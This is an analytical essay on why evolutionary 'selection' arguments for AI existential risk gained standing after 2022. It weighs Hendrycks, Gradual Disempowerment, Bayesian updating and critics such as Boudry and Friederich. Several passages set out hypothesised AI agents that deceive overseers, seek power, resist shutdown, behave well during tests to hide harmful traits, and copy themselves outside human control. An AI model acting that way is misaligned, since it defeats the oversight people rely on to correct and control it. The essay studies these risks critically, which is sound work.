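# Why Selection Arguments Regained Standing in AI Risk Thought After 2022: New Evidence or a Changed Community

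## What selection arguments claim and how they came back

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that advanced AI systems will kill everyone or leave humanity permanently unable to direct its own future. A small research field has studied this risk since about 2000, and its members disagree about how it would happen. Through most of the 2010s, the best-known account was the sudden-takeover argument, in which a single, very capable system with the wrong goals abruptly seizes control and nobody can take it back.

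Selection arguments hold that competition among many AI systems, or among the institutions that use them, will spread traits or arrangements harmful to humans, even if no system ever plots a takeover. Few people in the field gave these arguments much attention in the decade before 2022. Since then their standing, meaning how seriously researchers, funders and officials take them, has risen. An argument can gain standing without becoming any truer, so this section describes the arguments before their return. They have an agent version, in which competition selects among AI systems, and an institution version, in which it selects among the firms, states and cultures around those systems.

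### The agent version

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) is the fullest statement of the agent version. Dan Hendrycks, who works at the non-profit Center for AI Safety, wrote it for a wide audience rather than his usual readers in machine learning. He argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. He concludes that the most influential AI agents (systems that pursue tasks with some independence) will probably be selfish.

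The case for the premise about AI development starts from the Lewontin conditions. The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin formulated them to explain what a population needs for natural selection to occur, and none of them involves genes.

1. Variation: individuals differ in their traits. Hendrycks expects many AI agents, because companies, armies and private users want different things from them and will adapt general models to their own purposes.
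2. Retention: later individuals resemble earlier ones. Developers often build new systems by modifying old ones, and even when they train from scratch they reuse architectures and datasets that worked.
3. Differential fitness: variants spread at different rates. Users adopt some systems and drop others, and companies imitate whatever succeeds.

These conditions are easy to accept, and they hold even for web browsers, which Hendrycks uses as an example. But they establish only that some selection occurs, while his argument needs the stronger premise that selection may come to outweigh designers' intentions. He relies on competition to support that premise. In his illustrative story, human overseers check an AI's work carefully at first, find nothing to correct for months or years, and then drop the checks for the sake of efficiency. A company that keeps checking loses ground to competitors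 that have stopped.

Hendrycks ties the three conditions to the Price equation, a formula for how the average value of a trait changes from one generation to the next. In its standard form it reads:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w · Δz) / w̄

Here z is an individual's trait value, w is its fitness (how many successors it leaves), Δz is the difference between an individual and its successors, and a bar marks a population average. The covariance Cov(w, z) measures how strongly the trait and fitness vary together. It is zero if all individuals have the same trait value or the same fitness. The other term captures changes between individuals and their successors, so it can outweigh the effect of selection when successors retain the trait poorly.

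A made-up case shows how a small copying advantage can let a trait take over. Suppose half of all AI agents will break a law when they can do it unnoticed, half never will, and companies copy the lawbreakers 10% more often. If the copies are exact, the lawbreakers' share rises from 50% to about 52.4% in one generation and passes 99% after 49 generations. Hendrycks expects AI generations to be short, and he imagines systems that alter their own code hundreds or thousands of times an hour.

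Nothing in the equation settles whether lawbreakers do in fact spread faster. That depends on the claim that selection favours selfishness, and here his definition matters. Selfish behaviour, for Hendrycks, is behaviour that increases the spread of an agent's own information, often at the expense of others. Intent is irrelevant. Lions kill the cubs of rival males because lions that do so leave more offspring, and an AI that takes over a task and leaves a person jobless is often behaving selfishly in the same sense. On so broad a definition an ordinary successful product comes close to counting. The worrying part lies in the particular traits he expects to spread:

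- An agent under the instruction "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one under the instruction "don't break the law", and will tend to outperform it.
- An AI that only appears useful can win users as well as one that is useful.
- A system that operators find awkward to switch off will outlast one that they can switch off easily.
- An agent that gathers money and influence will get more done for its owner, who then has reason to keep it.

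Animals also evolve to cooperate. Hendrycks argues that the mechanisms biologists use to explain this, such as reciprocity and kinship, are unlikely to protect humans from AIs and may backfire. He accepts that global coordination on an unprecedented scale could stop the process, because selection needs competition.

### The institution version

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) begins by asking why economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do. People steer these systems deliberately by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, but the paper argues that their influence is mostly implicit. The systems serve people largely because they need people, and this is hard to notice because no one has ever seen a society that didn't need them.

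Consumer spending makes up around 70% of gross domestic product in the United States, and payment for labour has stayed near 60% for over a century. People can buy things mainly because they can do useful work. If AI does the work instead, most of the money no longer goes to workers, and their wants have less influence on what the economy produces.

States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If a government mistreats its people, the police it recruits from among them may refuse its orders. The paper's closest thing to a test case is the rentier state, which lives on oil or similar revenue and answers less to its citizens because it depends less on their taxes. The test is imperfect because even an oil state needs people to staff its army and ministries, while an AI-run state might not.

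Kulveit and colleagues use selection explicitly in their account of culture. They treat ideas and practices as variants that compete to spread, and until now every variant has needed human hosts. An ideology could do great harm, but one that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. That limit weakens once AI systems can write, pass on and consume cultural material.

Displacement drives the change in all three systems. A company that insists on human approval for each decision loses to one that delegates to AI, and a country that relies on human planners and soldiers falls behind rivals that use AI. The systems also cannot reliably check one another. If a government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, people can buy food again, but they now depend on a state that no longer needs them, so the problem has moved from the economy to politics.

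Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. Under relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable, perhaps richer than before, while the economy turns towards purposes unrelated to them. Under absolute disempowerment, AI activity outbids people for land, energy and raw materials until they struggle to meet basic needs. Kulveit and colleagues count the permanent loss of human influence as an existential catastrophe and think it could plausibly end in extinction.

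### The contrast with sudden takeover

*From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone, 2023), a history of the field, summarizes the older argument in a few steps. A jump in AI progress produces one generally capable, goal-directed system that can dominate the rest of the world. Almost any goal would lead such a system to acquire resources and prevent interference, a tendency philosophers call instrumental convergence. Building it therefore ends in catastrophe unless its designers are very careful.

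On that account, everything depends on the design of one system, and a careful developer who got there first could in principle save everyone. Hendrycks describes a case where a well-meaning laboratory called OpenMind finds the key algorithm and dominates the market, but he calls it highly improbable. In his own account, the careful developer's altruistic agents lose out to somebody else's less altruistic ones. Kulveit and colleagues go further, arguing that people could lose their influence even if every AI system did just what its owner asked, because the owners are under competitive pressure themselves.

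Speed is a less reliable way to tell the arguments apart. Both versions usually come with gradual progress, and Hendrycks says he expects many useful AIs to proliferate before any single one becomes all-powerful. But competition requires only more than one competitor, so it can also occur when progress is fast. The agent version also predicts some of the same behavior as the sudden takeover argument. Hendrycks's evolved agents deceive their overseers and seek power, much as the single misaligned system does, but the traits have different origins.

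### From 2001 to 2025

The economist Robin Hanson's 2001 model of an economy with machine intelligence had "Malthusian implications for population and wages", as quoted in AI Impacts' *Arguments for AI x-risk from destructive multi-agent dynamics*. Malthusian here means that population grows until incomes fall towards subsistence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom raised a related concern in 2002, when he included the erosion of human potential and values by evolutionary development in a list of existential risks. In 2004 he finished an essay, "The Future of Human Evolution", on how evolutionary trajectories that look like progress could end in dystopia. *Re: The Future of Human Evolution* (Wilson, 2004), a mailing list message, quotes Bostrom's remark that the essay had lain half-written since 2001.

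Ten years later Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which brought AI risk to a wide audience. Burden and colleagues call its single-system scenario the "classic" one that most people remember, and add that the book contains many others. One of those, in which a civilisation keeps growing while it optimises away human consciousness, is close to a selection argument. Bostrom still held the idea, but his readers mostly overlooked it.

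In 2019 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano wrote "What Failure Looks Like", in which he doubted that humans would lose power suddenly. Part of the essay concerns measurement, which Burden and colleagues illustrate with an AI system in law enforcement that learns to reduce reported crime instead of actual crime. In another part, which is closer to a selection argument, Christiano argues that training, like economies and ecosystems, can give rise to "greedy" patterns that expand their own influence.

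Andrew Critch went further in his 2021 post *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. He tells several stories in which AI leads to human extinction, although no single human or machine is the cause. His "robust agent-agnostic processes" are patterns that persist whichever agents take part in them, so aligning or shutting down one system or company would not be enough to avert the outcome. He believed this held for both slow and fast AI development. A 2023 paper by Critch and Stuart Russell gave the example of a "production web", in which companies automate, prefer to trade with other automated companies, and end up in a closed loop where they have no commercial reason to protect people.

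Hendrycks's paper came out in March 2023. *Gradual Disempowerment* followed in January 2025. A month later, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) listed selection pressures among seven factors that can make groups of AI systems fail.

Most of the ideas were in print by 2021, before ChatGPT and before governments took much interest in AI safety. Developments after 2022 may have led people to take the ideas seriously and state them more fully, but they cannot have produced Christiano's post or Critch's.

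### How large the revival was

By the middle of 2025 selection arguments had a modest but recognised place in the research literature. In July the International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the main venues in AI research, published a version of the January paper as *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. Position papers argue for a view instead of reporting a result. Acceptance suggests that reviewers found the case worth debating, but does not necessarily mean they found it correct.

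The report by Hammond and colleagues has more than forty authors from universities, AI companies and non-profits, which is a sign of wider interest. They warn, however, that authorship does not imply agreement with everything in it. They give selection pressures about four pages and cite Hendrycks on how competition could favour traits such as deception and aggression. They also say that researchers have given relatively little thought to what interaction among AI systems in particular might select for.

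Some of these works also share authors. Jan Kulveit co-wrote both 2025 works. David Krueger, who also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, had written with Critch in 2020 about the side effects of many AI systems interacting. Publications by overlapping groups are weaker evidence of a broad shift than the same number by unconnected authors would be.

*Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* (Grace and Young, 2024), a list written for the research group AI Impacts in August 2024, points the other way. For most of the arguments, it names people who had discussed them favourably. Under "multi-agent dynamics", the entry that covers selection, it names only Hanson (2001). Neither Critch nor Hendrycks's paper, by then seventeen months old, appears.

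This should not be given too much weight, because two other arguments on the AI Impacts list have only one name beside them, two have none, and the group's separate page on multi-agent dynamics carried a notice that it was incomplete. Part of the institution version also appears under another heading, "loss of control via inferiority", where people hand most decisions to more competent systems and lose control of the future. That entry has three supporters, including Christiano, but it leaves out the competition that makes it hard for people to refuse to hand over decisions. The date of the Hanson entry is odd, since every other endorsement on the list comes from 2014 or later, but for this argument the compilers went back 23 years.

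In January 2025, Kulveit and colleagues similarly wrote that discussion of AI risk still focused largely on deliberate misuse and on abrupt action by misaligned systems. They had some reason to stress the neglect of the risk they were introducing, but the AI Impacts list, which other people drew up five months earlier, fits their description.

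## How to tell a response to evidence from a change in the community

A field can come to treat an argument as more important in at least four ways, so the rise of selection arguments after 2022 has several possible explanations.

1. New observation: people see something happen that bears on the argument, such as a company dropping a safety check because its rival has dropped one.
2. New argument: people meet reasoning they had not come across, or a clearer version of reasoning they had, while the facts they know stay the same.
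3. Changed membership: people who find the argument plausible join the field, or people who doubt it leave.
4. Changed attention and rewards: funders, journals or officials begin to favour work on the argument, so more people write about it, whether or not they believe it any more than before.

Only a new observation is new evidence in the ordinary sense. A new argument can still give people good reason to change their minds, as philosophers of science have argued since 1980. Changes in the community's membership or rewards are no reason to think a selection argument is true, though they can lead to research that finds such a reason. In practice these causes can combine, since a striking observation can draw in new people who bring new arguments.

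### Credence and the likelihood ratio

A credence is the probability that a person gives to a claim. Bayesian epistemology studies how credences ought to change, and its main rule covers learning from an observation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* illustrates the rule with the solar eclipse of 1919. Einstein's general relativity entailed that the Sun bends starlight, and two expeditions found that it does, which surprised physicists. Someone who learns this should give zero credence to every possibility in which starlight does not bend, and scale up the others by a common factor so that they sum to one. The theory gains more credence if the person had placed more on the excluded possibilities.

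Observations about AI rarely exclude anything so cleanly. A company might drop a safety check under competitive pressure even if the selection argument is false. The likelihood ratio deals with such cases. It is the probability of the observation if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false, and it works on odds:

odds after the observation = likelihood ratio × odds before it

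A person with 10% credence in the selection argument holds odds of 1 to 9. If they observe something that is three times as likely if the argument is true as it would be if the argument were false, their odds become 3 to 9, a credence of 25%. An observation that is equally likely either way leaves their credence unchanged, and one that is less likely if the argument is true lowers it.

The formula gives the size of the update but not the starting credence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, subjective Bayesians permit any coherent starting credences, while objective Bayesians also want them to be free from bias. Two researchers with different starting credences could therefore agree on the likelihood ratio of every observation and still end up at 10% and 25%.

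Rewards can change how strongly a finding supports a claim. Suppose a team looking for harmful behaviour among competing AI systems has an 80% chance of reporting it if the selection argument is true and a 10% chance if it is false. A positive report then has a likelihood ratio of 8. Now suppose a funder pays ten such teams to work independently, and those that find nothing stay silent. At least one team is almost certain to announce a finding if the argument is true, but the chance is still about 65% if it is false, so the likelihood ratio for hearing of at least one finding is only about 1.5.

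### Old facts and new arguments

General relativity also drew support from a fact that nobody needed an eclipse to discover. Astronomers had known since the nineteenth century that Mercury's orbit turns slightly faster than Newton's theory allowed. In 1915 Einstein worked out that his own theory gave the right figure, and physicists have counted this in its favour ever since. The Bayesian rule seems unable to explain why. Einstein was already certain of Mercury's motion, so he had no possibilities left to exclude. With H for the theory and E for the old fact:

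P(H | E) = P(H and E) / P(E) = P(H) / 1 = P(H)

On this calculation his credence in general relativity should not have moved at all.

The philosopher Clark Glymour raised this problem of old evidence in his 1980 book *Theory and Evidence*. Daniel Garber quotes his examples of Copernicus and Newton, who, like Einstein, argued from observations others had made long before. Jan Sprenger and Stephan Hartmann, in a book quoted in Bayesian Spectacles' *the problem of old evidence*, count it among "the most troubling and persistent challenges" for Bayesian accounts of confirmation.

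Garber answers that the standard Bayesian model wrongly treats people as logically omniscient, meaning that they already see every consequence of every theory. Einstein, for example, learned in 1915 that general relativity entails Mercury's motion, and wrote that this gave him heart palpitations. Richard Jeffrey, in *Bayesianism with a Human Face*, adds to Garber's treatment and prefers to call the problem one of "new explanation of common knowledge".

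Others reach a similar conclusion by different arguments. Nevin Climenhaga takes probability to measure how strongly one thing supports another, regardless of what anyone believes, so a person's prior certainty about Mercury's orbit doesn't stop it from supporting Einstein's theory. William Jefferys, in *Bayesians Can Learn from Old Data*, thinks Glymour made an elementary error. None of them thinks Einstein was wrong to be encouraged by Mercury's orbit.

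Hendrycks's 2023 paper relied heavily on familiar facts. Biologists knew what natural selection requires, and people who followed the AI industry knew that developers reuse architectures and datasets. A reader who had never put these facts together could learn from the paper that Lewontin's conditions for natural selection hold for AI systems, and could reasonably become more confident in its argument without observing anything new.

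An argument should change someone's view only if it shows them a connection they hadn't already considered. Suppose somebody read Christiano in 2019 and Critch in 2021, thought hard about what competition would do, and settled on a probability of 10%. If a better-written version of the same case moves them to 25%, they are probably counting the same considerations twice. A good argument can also feel like stronger evidence than it is, because clever people build persuasive cases for false conclusions. The strength of the evidence from finding an argument, its likelihood ratio, depends on how much more often arguments that good turn up for true claims than for false ones.

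### How an average can rise when nobody changes their mind

Imagine a research field of 100 people whose average credence in the selection argument is 10%. Over three years 150 newcomers arrive, and their average is 25%. Nobody in either group changes their mind. The new average for the field is:

(100 × 10% + 150 × 25%) / 250 = 19%

Surveys before and after would show the field's average credence almost doubling. This is a composition effect, a change in a group's average that comes from a change in who is in the group. An outsider who read the surveys as a record of people learning would be misled. Moving one person from 10% to 19% takes an observation with a likelihood ratio of about 2.1, but a change in membership can raise the average by the same amount without any new observation.

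Departures can also raise the average credence without anyone changing their mind. Suppose half of the original 100 people hold a credence of 4% and the other half 16%, and then 30 of the people at 4% leave for other work. The average rises from 10% to about 12.6%.

Changes in membership can also hide a real change of mind. Suppose all 100 veterans raised their estimate of the risk from 10% to 25% while 150 newcomers arrived with an average estimate of 4%. A survey would show the field's average rising only from 10% to 12.4%, although every veteran had become much more worried.

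Real headcounts can show how large such an effect was, but not why the newcomers hold 25%. They may have had different starting credences, or they may have seen something persuasive before they joined, in which case their 25% is also a response to evidence. Neither the newcomers nor the original 100 are likely to be typical of people who have looked at the question, because someone who finds AI risk far-fetched has little reason to apply for a job in AI safety.

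### Whether a social cause discredits a belief

Even if newcomers and new grants explained the whole revival, that would not make the selection argument a bad one. Rejecting it for that reason would be what philosophers call the genetic fallacy, which means rejecting a claim because of how people came to believe it. How well Lewontin's conditions fit AI systems does not depend on who funded the writing about selection.

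A more careful critic would ask whether the argument's new supporters are entitled to their confidence, without disputing the argument itself. Philosophers call this the problem of irrelevant influences, and their usual example is G. A. Cohen, who chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school in 1961, more or less on a whim. He later noticed that philosophers of his generation from Oxford tended to accept the analytic/synthetic distinction, between sentences that are true by meaning alone and those whose truth depends on the world. Philosophers from Harvard tended to reject it, although both groups knew the same arguments. Cohen accepted it, apparently because he had gone to Oxford, and this disturbed him.

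*You just believe that because* (White 2010) argues that a belief's having a cause need not count against it. White believes that his friend Tom's baby is a boy because he remembers that the baby's name is Owen, and this memory both helps to cause the belief and justifies it. Choosing Oxford gave Cohen no such justification, but White argues that the worry in his case comes from something other than the belief's cause, chiefly disagreement, because able people at Harvard had heard the same arguments and rejected the distinction. White also resists the demand that people find independent grounds for trusting the reasoning behind each belief. Hardly any belief would meet that demand, because people have to rely on their own reasoning at some point.

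Katia Vavova's *Irrelevant Influences* (2016) offers the strongest case on the other side. She imagines a woman in an experiment who watches a short video and then reads data on pet therapy for chronically ill elderly patients. The data convince her that the therapy works. The experimenters then email her to say that, for half the participants, the video contained subliminal cues towards one reading of the data, and that all of those participants adopted it. The woman cannot find out which half she was in.

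The participant can't reply that pet therapy works, that she believes it works, and that she must therefore have been in the half who read the data correctly. The experimenter might have been primed by something too, but has no particular reason to think so, whereas the participant has a 50% chance of having misread the data. The higher that chance, the more she should worry, whether or not anybody disagrees with her about pet therapy.

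Vavova concludes that people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good reason, independent of the belief and the arguments for it, to think they are mistaken about it. This is a weaker demand than the one White attacks. Lacking independent proof that they are reliable does not give people a reason to think they are unreliable, so the principle does not undermine belief in general.

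For Cohen, the answer depends on the details. He thought Oxford and Harvard trained philosophers equally well, yet their graduates disagreed, so he had reason to suspect that he might be wrong. In Vavova's variation, Harvard's W. V. Quine is hugely charismatic and Oxford's A. J. Ayer is a total bore. Cohen could then reasonably have supposed that Harvard students were more likely to follow their teacher blindly, and he could have kept his view.

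On both accounts, showing that a belief has a social cause is not enough to discredit it. If a critic complains that somebody takes selection seriously only because a foundation pays them to, the critic must also give a reason to think the foundation's money leads people into error. White and Vavova differ more when nobody dissents. White can count people who would have disagreed had they been there, and he grants that Cohen should still worry if Harvard had no graduate students but would have produced doubters if it had. Vavova replies that possible dissenters exist for almost any belief, so they cannot explain why some influences are worse than others. Her view seems the better guide to a growing research field, because like-minded people who do the hiring may keep out the colleagues whose disagreement would have given them reason to worry.

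Seyed Mohammad Yarandi's *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors* (2023) discusses "gray cases", in which learning that a belief has an irrelevant cause gives a person reason to re-examine the question but not to abandon the belief. Someone who picked up the selection argument from an introductory course's reading list is probably in that position.

Social influences can also explain why someone ignored selection arguments in 2015. People who entered the field through Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and remembered mainly its single-system scenario, may have had little occasion to consider selection. If entering through *Gradual Disempowerment* makes a credence of 25% suspect, then a credence of 10% is also suspect in someone who entered through *Superintelligence*. Vavova points out that people generally cannot correct for an influence without knowing how it affected them. A critic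 who discounts the revival for its social causes therefore cannot simply return to the credences of 2015, because those had social causes too.

### Three tests for a proposed cause

Dates, surveys and comparisons with other arguments can eliminate some explanations, although nobody can observe how the field would have developed without ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released in November 2022, or without the money and officials that came in afterwards.

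Timing is the easiest thing to check. An observation made after the revival cannot have caused it. An experiment from 2025 may be an excellent reason to believe the selection argument today, but it cannot have prompted Hendrycks's paper, which came out in March 2023. The argument gained standing over several years, so each step needs its own date. The same experiment could have influenced people who took up the argument in 2026. Authors also start writing months before they publish, so a cause has to come before the drafting. Passing this test proves little, because many things happened before March 2023 without causing the revival.

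Surveying the same people twice shows whether members changed their minds or the membership changed. If the 100 original members in the invented example still average 10%, the newcomers account for the whole rise. If the original members now average 19%, something changed their minds, though it could have been an observation, an argument or a wish to fit in with new colleagues. Their own accounts help to identify which, but should be treated with some caution, because people misremember what they used to think and would rather credit a good argument than funding. People who left the field, who may have been its main doubters, will often be missing from the second survey.

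A proposed cause should also explain why this argument gained standing rather than any other. ChatGPT persuaded many people that powerful AI was closer than they had thought, but that is a reason to worry about sudden takeover, terrorism and unemployment as well as selection. If the number of papers on every AI risk tripled, the share on selection would stay the same. Similarly, fast progress may be about as probable if the sudden-takeover argument is right as if the selection argument is right. The likelihood ratio between the two would then be close to one, and fast progress would give nobody a reason to prefer either, even if it made both more credible than the view that AI is safe. A close race between several companies would be a more specific cause, because the selection argument depends on competition, unlike the sudden-takeover argument.

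## Which observations should change belief in the argument

Car designs, languages, legal systems and musical genres all evolve by natural selection, at least under the definition that selection arguments use. Hendrycks lists them alongside AI agents in an appendix to his 2023 paper and describes how each meets the Lewontin conditions. He does not think every evolving structure endangers people. A car design is not an agent, a political party cannot exist without humans, and many other organisms don't compete with humans very hard.

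Finding that AI systems meet the conditions should therefore raise credence in the agent version very little. They have to meet the conditions if the agent version is true, but they almost certainly meet them even if it is false, as web browsers and aircraft do. Suppose that 94% of harmless technologies meet the conditions. The likelihood ratio is then 1 divided by 0.94, or about 1.06, which raises a credence of 10% to 10.5%. The opposite finding would have mattered far more, because the agent version would have been false if AI systems did not vary or did not resemble their predecessors.

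In lecture slides on the paper, Hendrycks writes that "ours is a question of degree", whereas other arguments about AI risk leave open whether the hazard will appear at all. He means that some selection is certain and only its intensity is in doubt. He expects selection to be intense because he expects a lot of competition and variation, but it could also be too weak to cause harm.

The argument needs three more premises to get from the Lewontin conditions to danger. Selection must be strong enough to outweigh what designers deliberately put in or take out. The traits that help a system spread must also hurt people. And competitors must fail to agree on limits, since an agreement that held would remove much of the competition. An observation matters to the extent that it bears on one of these premises.

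### Selection against correction

The Price equation gives the first premise a definite meaning:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w · Δz) / w̄

The earlier example of lawbreaking agents used only the covariance term because the copies were exact. Now suppose companies in a market run many AI agents of two kinds. A strict agent asks a person before it does anything risky, and a lax agent goes ahead without asking. Let z be 1 for a lax agent and 0 for a strict one, so z̄ is the share of lax agents. The covariance term is positive if lax agents leave more copies than strict ones. The other term weights the change in z between each agent and its copies by the number of copies, and it is negative if developers retrain some lax copies to be strict. Dividing by w̄ turns numbers of copies into shares.

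Suppose lax agents start at 10% of the population and each leaves 1.1 copies for every copy a strict agent leaves. Without correction, their share reaches about 22% after 10 rounds and 55% after 25.

If developers convert 5% of lax copies to strict each round, selection adds 0.89 of a percentage point to the lax share in the first round and correction removes 0.54. The share still grows, but it reaches only about 21% after 25 rounds. It eventually settles at 45%, where selection adds about 2.4 percentage points each round and correction removes the same amount.

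For a copying advantage s (here 0.1) and a correction rate c (here 0.05), the share settles at:

long-run lax share = 1 − c(1 + s) / s

The lax variant's long-run share reaches zero when the correction rate c is 0.1/1.1, or about 9.1%. Above that rate the variant dies out, though slowly if the rate is only just above it. If lax agents instead spread 1.5 times as fast as strict ones, a 5% correction rate leaves them with 85% of the market, and developers would have to convert a third of the lax copies each round to eliminate them.

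Selection operates in every one of these cases, so observing it barely helps to predict the outcome. An estimate of s and c in a real market would help, though both are likely to change. Finding lax agents costs money, so a company under pressure may search less thoroughly, which would lower c just when s is rising. A regulator could raise c for every company at once.

### Cowen's request for a model

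In *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, an April 2023 post on Marginal Revolution, the blog he co-writes, the economist Tyler Cowen asked for a formal model with two assumptions. Hendrycks put the probability of doom above 80%, and Cowen could not see how a verbal argument justified so extreme a conclusion when biology and economics are full of formal models.

One relevant observation is that people will copy and recommend the AI systems that please them, at least in the early days. Cowen grants that some users might want a ruthless agent, but points out that most people don't look for ruthlessness when they hire an assistant. In the hypothetical market, this could reverse lax agents' advantage. If companies copied strict agents 10% more often than lax ones, the lax share would fall from 10% to about 4% in 10 rounds, even if developers corrected nothing.

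Cowen's other assumption is that people can use contracts to control AI systems, as they do with employees whose work they cannot fully observe. In the standard theory, an employer can sometimes get the best possible result from an agent that is indifferent to risk. A risk-averse agent will shirk somewhat but still do a fair amount of work. If AI systems shirked altogether, people might stop investing in them, and selection would work in people's favour.

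Both assumptions seem right where users can see what they are getting, but they are weaker where a system only appears useful, because users will reward it anyway. A contract also protects only the people who sign it, and an owner may be very pleased with an agent that makes them money by cheating strangers.

The example of lax and strict agents above does not meet Cowen's request, because it assumes a 10% advantage without explaining it. A proper model would derive the advantage from what users want, what they can observe and what rival companies offer. Without such a model, both the direction and the strength of selection are uncertain.

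### Dogs, aircraft and reactors

*The Selfish Machine?*, by the philosophers Boudry and Friederich, argues that whether selection makes AI systems selfish depends on who does the selecting. They accept that AI systems meet the Lewontin conditions, but note that dogs do too. Breeders chose which dogs could reproduce, killed the aggressive ones or kept them from breeding, and produced many meek and obedient breeds. Blind selection, in which nobody chooses, is the kind that tends to produce selfishness. Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of shifting the meaning of selection by showing that AI development meets a definition broad enough to include dog breeding, then drawing a conclusion that holds only for blind selection.

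Boudry and Friederich argue that AI systems remain domesticated because humans control their reproduction. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by making varied copies of itself and competing in the wild. They add other differences from biological evolution, using the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's idea that a process can be more or less Darwinian along several dimensions. Developers borrow features from rival products as well as from a system's own predecessors. They make large redesigns instead of many small changes, and they can partly foresee what a change will do.

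Hendrycks considers the distinction between natural and artificial selection in his appendix and finds it unhelpful. He argues that developers nominally choose which systems to build, but competition largely determines what they choose. Anyone who calls natural selection negligible would have to show that AI systems will adapt slowly and that there will be few different agents and little competition. Dog breeding suggests that critics could instead accept that selection will be intense and dispute which traits it will favor. Breeders can select very intensely for docility, since the intensity of selection affects how fast a population changes but does not determine which trait wins.

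Boudry and Friederich take seriously the worry that a market of companies may not be much like a careful breeder, and they reply with historical examples. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer, partly because passengers punish unsafe airlines. The Lockerbie bombing of 1988 revealed security failures at Pan Am, and the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power became one of the safest sources per unit of energy, although some early critics expected competition to erode its safety standards.

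These cases support Boudry and Friederich less than they seem to, because regulation produced much of the improvement in safety in both industries. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry (2025) names public fear of radiation as the main reason, apart from the technology itself, that nuclear power became steadily safer. The history is therefore mostly evidence about coordination, since it shows that a society can impose limits on competing companies. It is much weaker evidence about what competition favours when nobody imposes limits.

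Boudry and Friederich also concede that AI is harder to control than a nuclear reactor in two respects. A regulator can list a reactor's failure modes, such as loss of coolant, but a general-purpose AI system can fail in far more ways. Engineers also understand how reactors work, while much of what happens inside a deep learning system is opaque even to its makers. Boudry and Friederich reply that farmers bred crops for millennia without knowing about genes, and that their selection was not blind in the way that favours selfishness. But they mention that some potato varieties became poisonous along the way. Breeders cannot select against a harmful trait they cannot detect, however much control they have over reproduction.

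An AI system that understands how its developers judge it could make a harmful trait harder to detect by behaving well during tests. Boudry and Friederich find this close to circular, since a system must already be selfish to want to hide its selfishness. Their objection is fair against the claim that selection turns honest systems into schemers, but weaker against deception without intent. Hendrycks notes that when people reward answers they believe to be true, they also reward convincing errors, even if the system has no motive to deceive.

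Boudry and Friederich do not claim that domesticated AI would be safe, since an army could breed AI systems for lethality and keep full control of their reproduction. They also agree with Hendrycks that AI systems could be a grave danger if they "go feral", meaning that they reproduce without human control and compete for resources. Working on the paper made Boudry take evolutionary scenarios more seriously and made Friederich, who had been the more worried of the two, less afraid that evolution will produce selfish AI.

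### How close AI is to going feral

The dispute resumed in 2026, when the biologists Müller and Szathmáry and the AI researcher Steels published *Evolvable AI* in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. *Evolvable AI* makes nearly the same distinction as Boudry and Friederich, between a "breeder" scenario, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, and an "ecosystem" scenario, in which selection arises from the environment. The main disagreement is about how near the ecosystem scenario is.

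In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry quotes and answers objections from Müller and colleagues. They think the comparison with farm animals is falsely reassuring because breeders selected for traits such as fur colour and milk, which don't affect who is in control, whereas developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, which is what lets humans control animals. Boudry replies that chess programs have far surpassed the best human players without becoming harder to control. This is only modest evidence, since a chess program can only choose moves.

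Müller and colleagues also argue that nobody controls the breeding. Anyone can copy and modify an open-weight model, whose developer has published its trained parameters. Boudry answers that medieval farmers had no central plan either, and that thousands of breeders with different tastes are less likely to converge on one selfish type. He has a point, unless some trait, perhaps being hard to delete, helps a system spread regardless of what its breeder wants.

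They next object that even if AI companies select for docility, platforms may later select for engagement, and criminals for attack capability. Boudry agrees that this could do social harm and compares it to tobacco companies designing cigarettes to be as addictive as possible. But he attributes the harm to human intentions such as profit, not to blind evolution.

This concedes a great deal to the general selection argument, which claims that competition will spread harmful traits whether or not anyone intends the harm. Cigarette makers selected deliberately, and their product still killed people. Boudry's case counts against a narrower claim, that competition will give AI systems drives for survival and dominance. Someone who holds only the narrower claim should not treat addictive chatbots as evidence for it.

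One example from the exchange shows why it matters who decides which programs leave copies. The Darwin Gödel Machine is an experimental system in which AI coding agents rewrite their own code, and the variants go into an archive from which later versions descend. Müller and colleagues see it as a step towards the ecosystem scenario. Boudry points out that people chose the coding tests that largely determine which agents produce offspring. He contrasts the system with Tierra, a simulation in which small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time without human oversight. Tierra produced parasites, and then parasites that lived off other parasites. Both sides accept that blind selection can do this in software.

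Boudry concedes that some AI systems will plausibly go feral, through accident or malice. *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of how farm animals and crops return to the wild, lends this some support from biology, describing domestication as not always a one-way process. Boudry also accepts that attempts to wipe out feral AI would favour the strains best at escaping. He nevertheless expects something like the long contest between computer viruses and antivirus software, in which neither side wins for good. He thinks feral AI threatens human existence only if it improves itself too quickly for anyone to respond.

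In July, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered in *Reply to Boudry*. Their best point is that people will have to judge complex AI systems by how they behave, and such tests may miss rare but catastrophic failures even when a human controls the breeding. In the invented market, this means developers may be unable to raise the correction rate enough because they cannot find all the lax agents. Müller and colleagues also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves. They acknowledge that evolution did not produce this ability, but say it opens a route to the ecosystem scenario.

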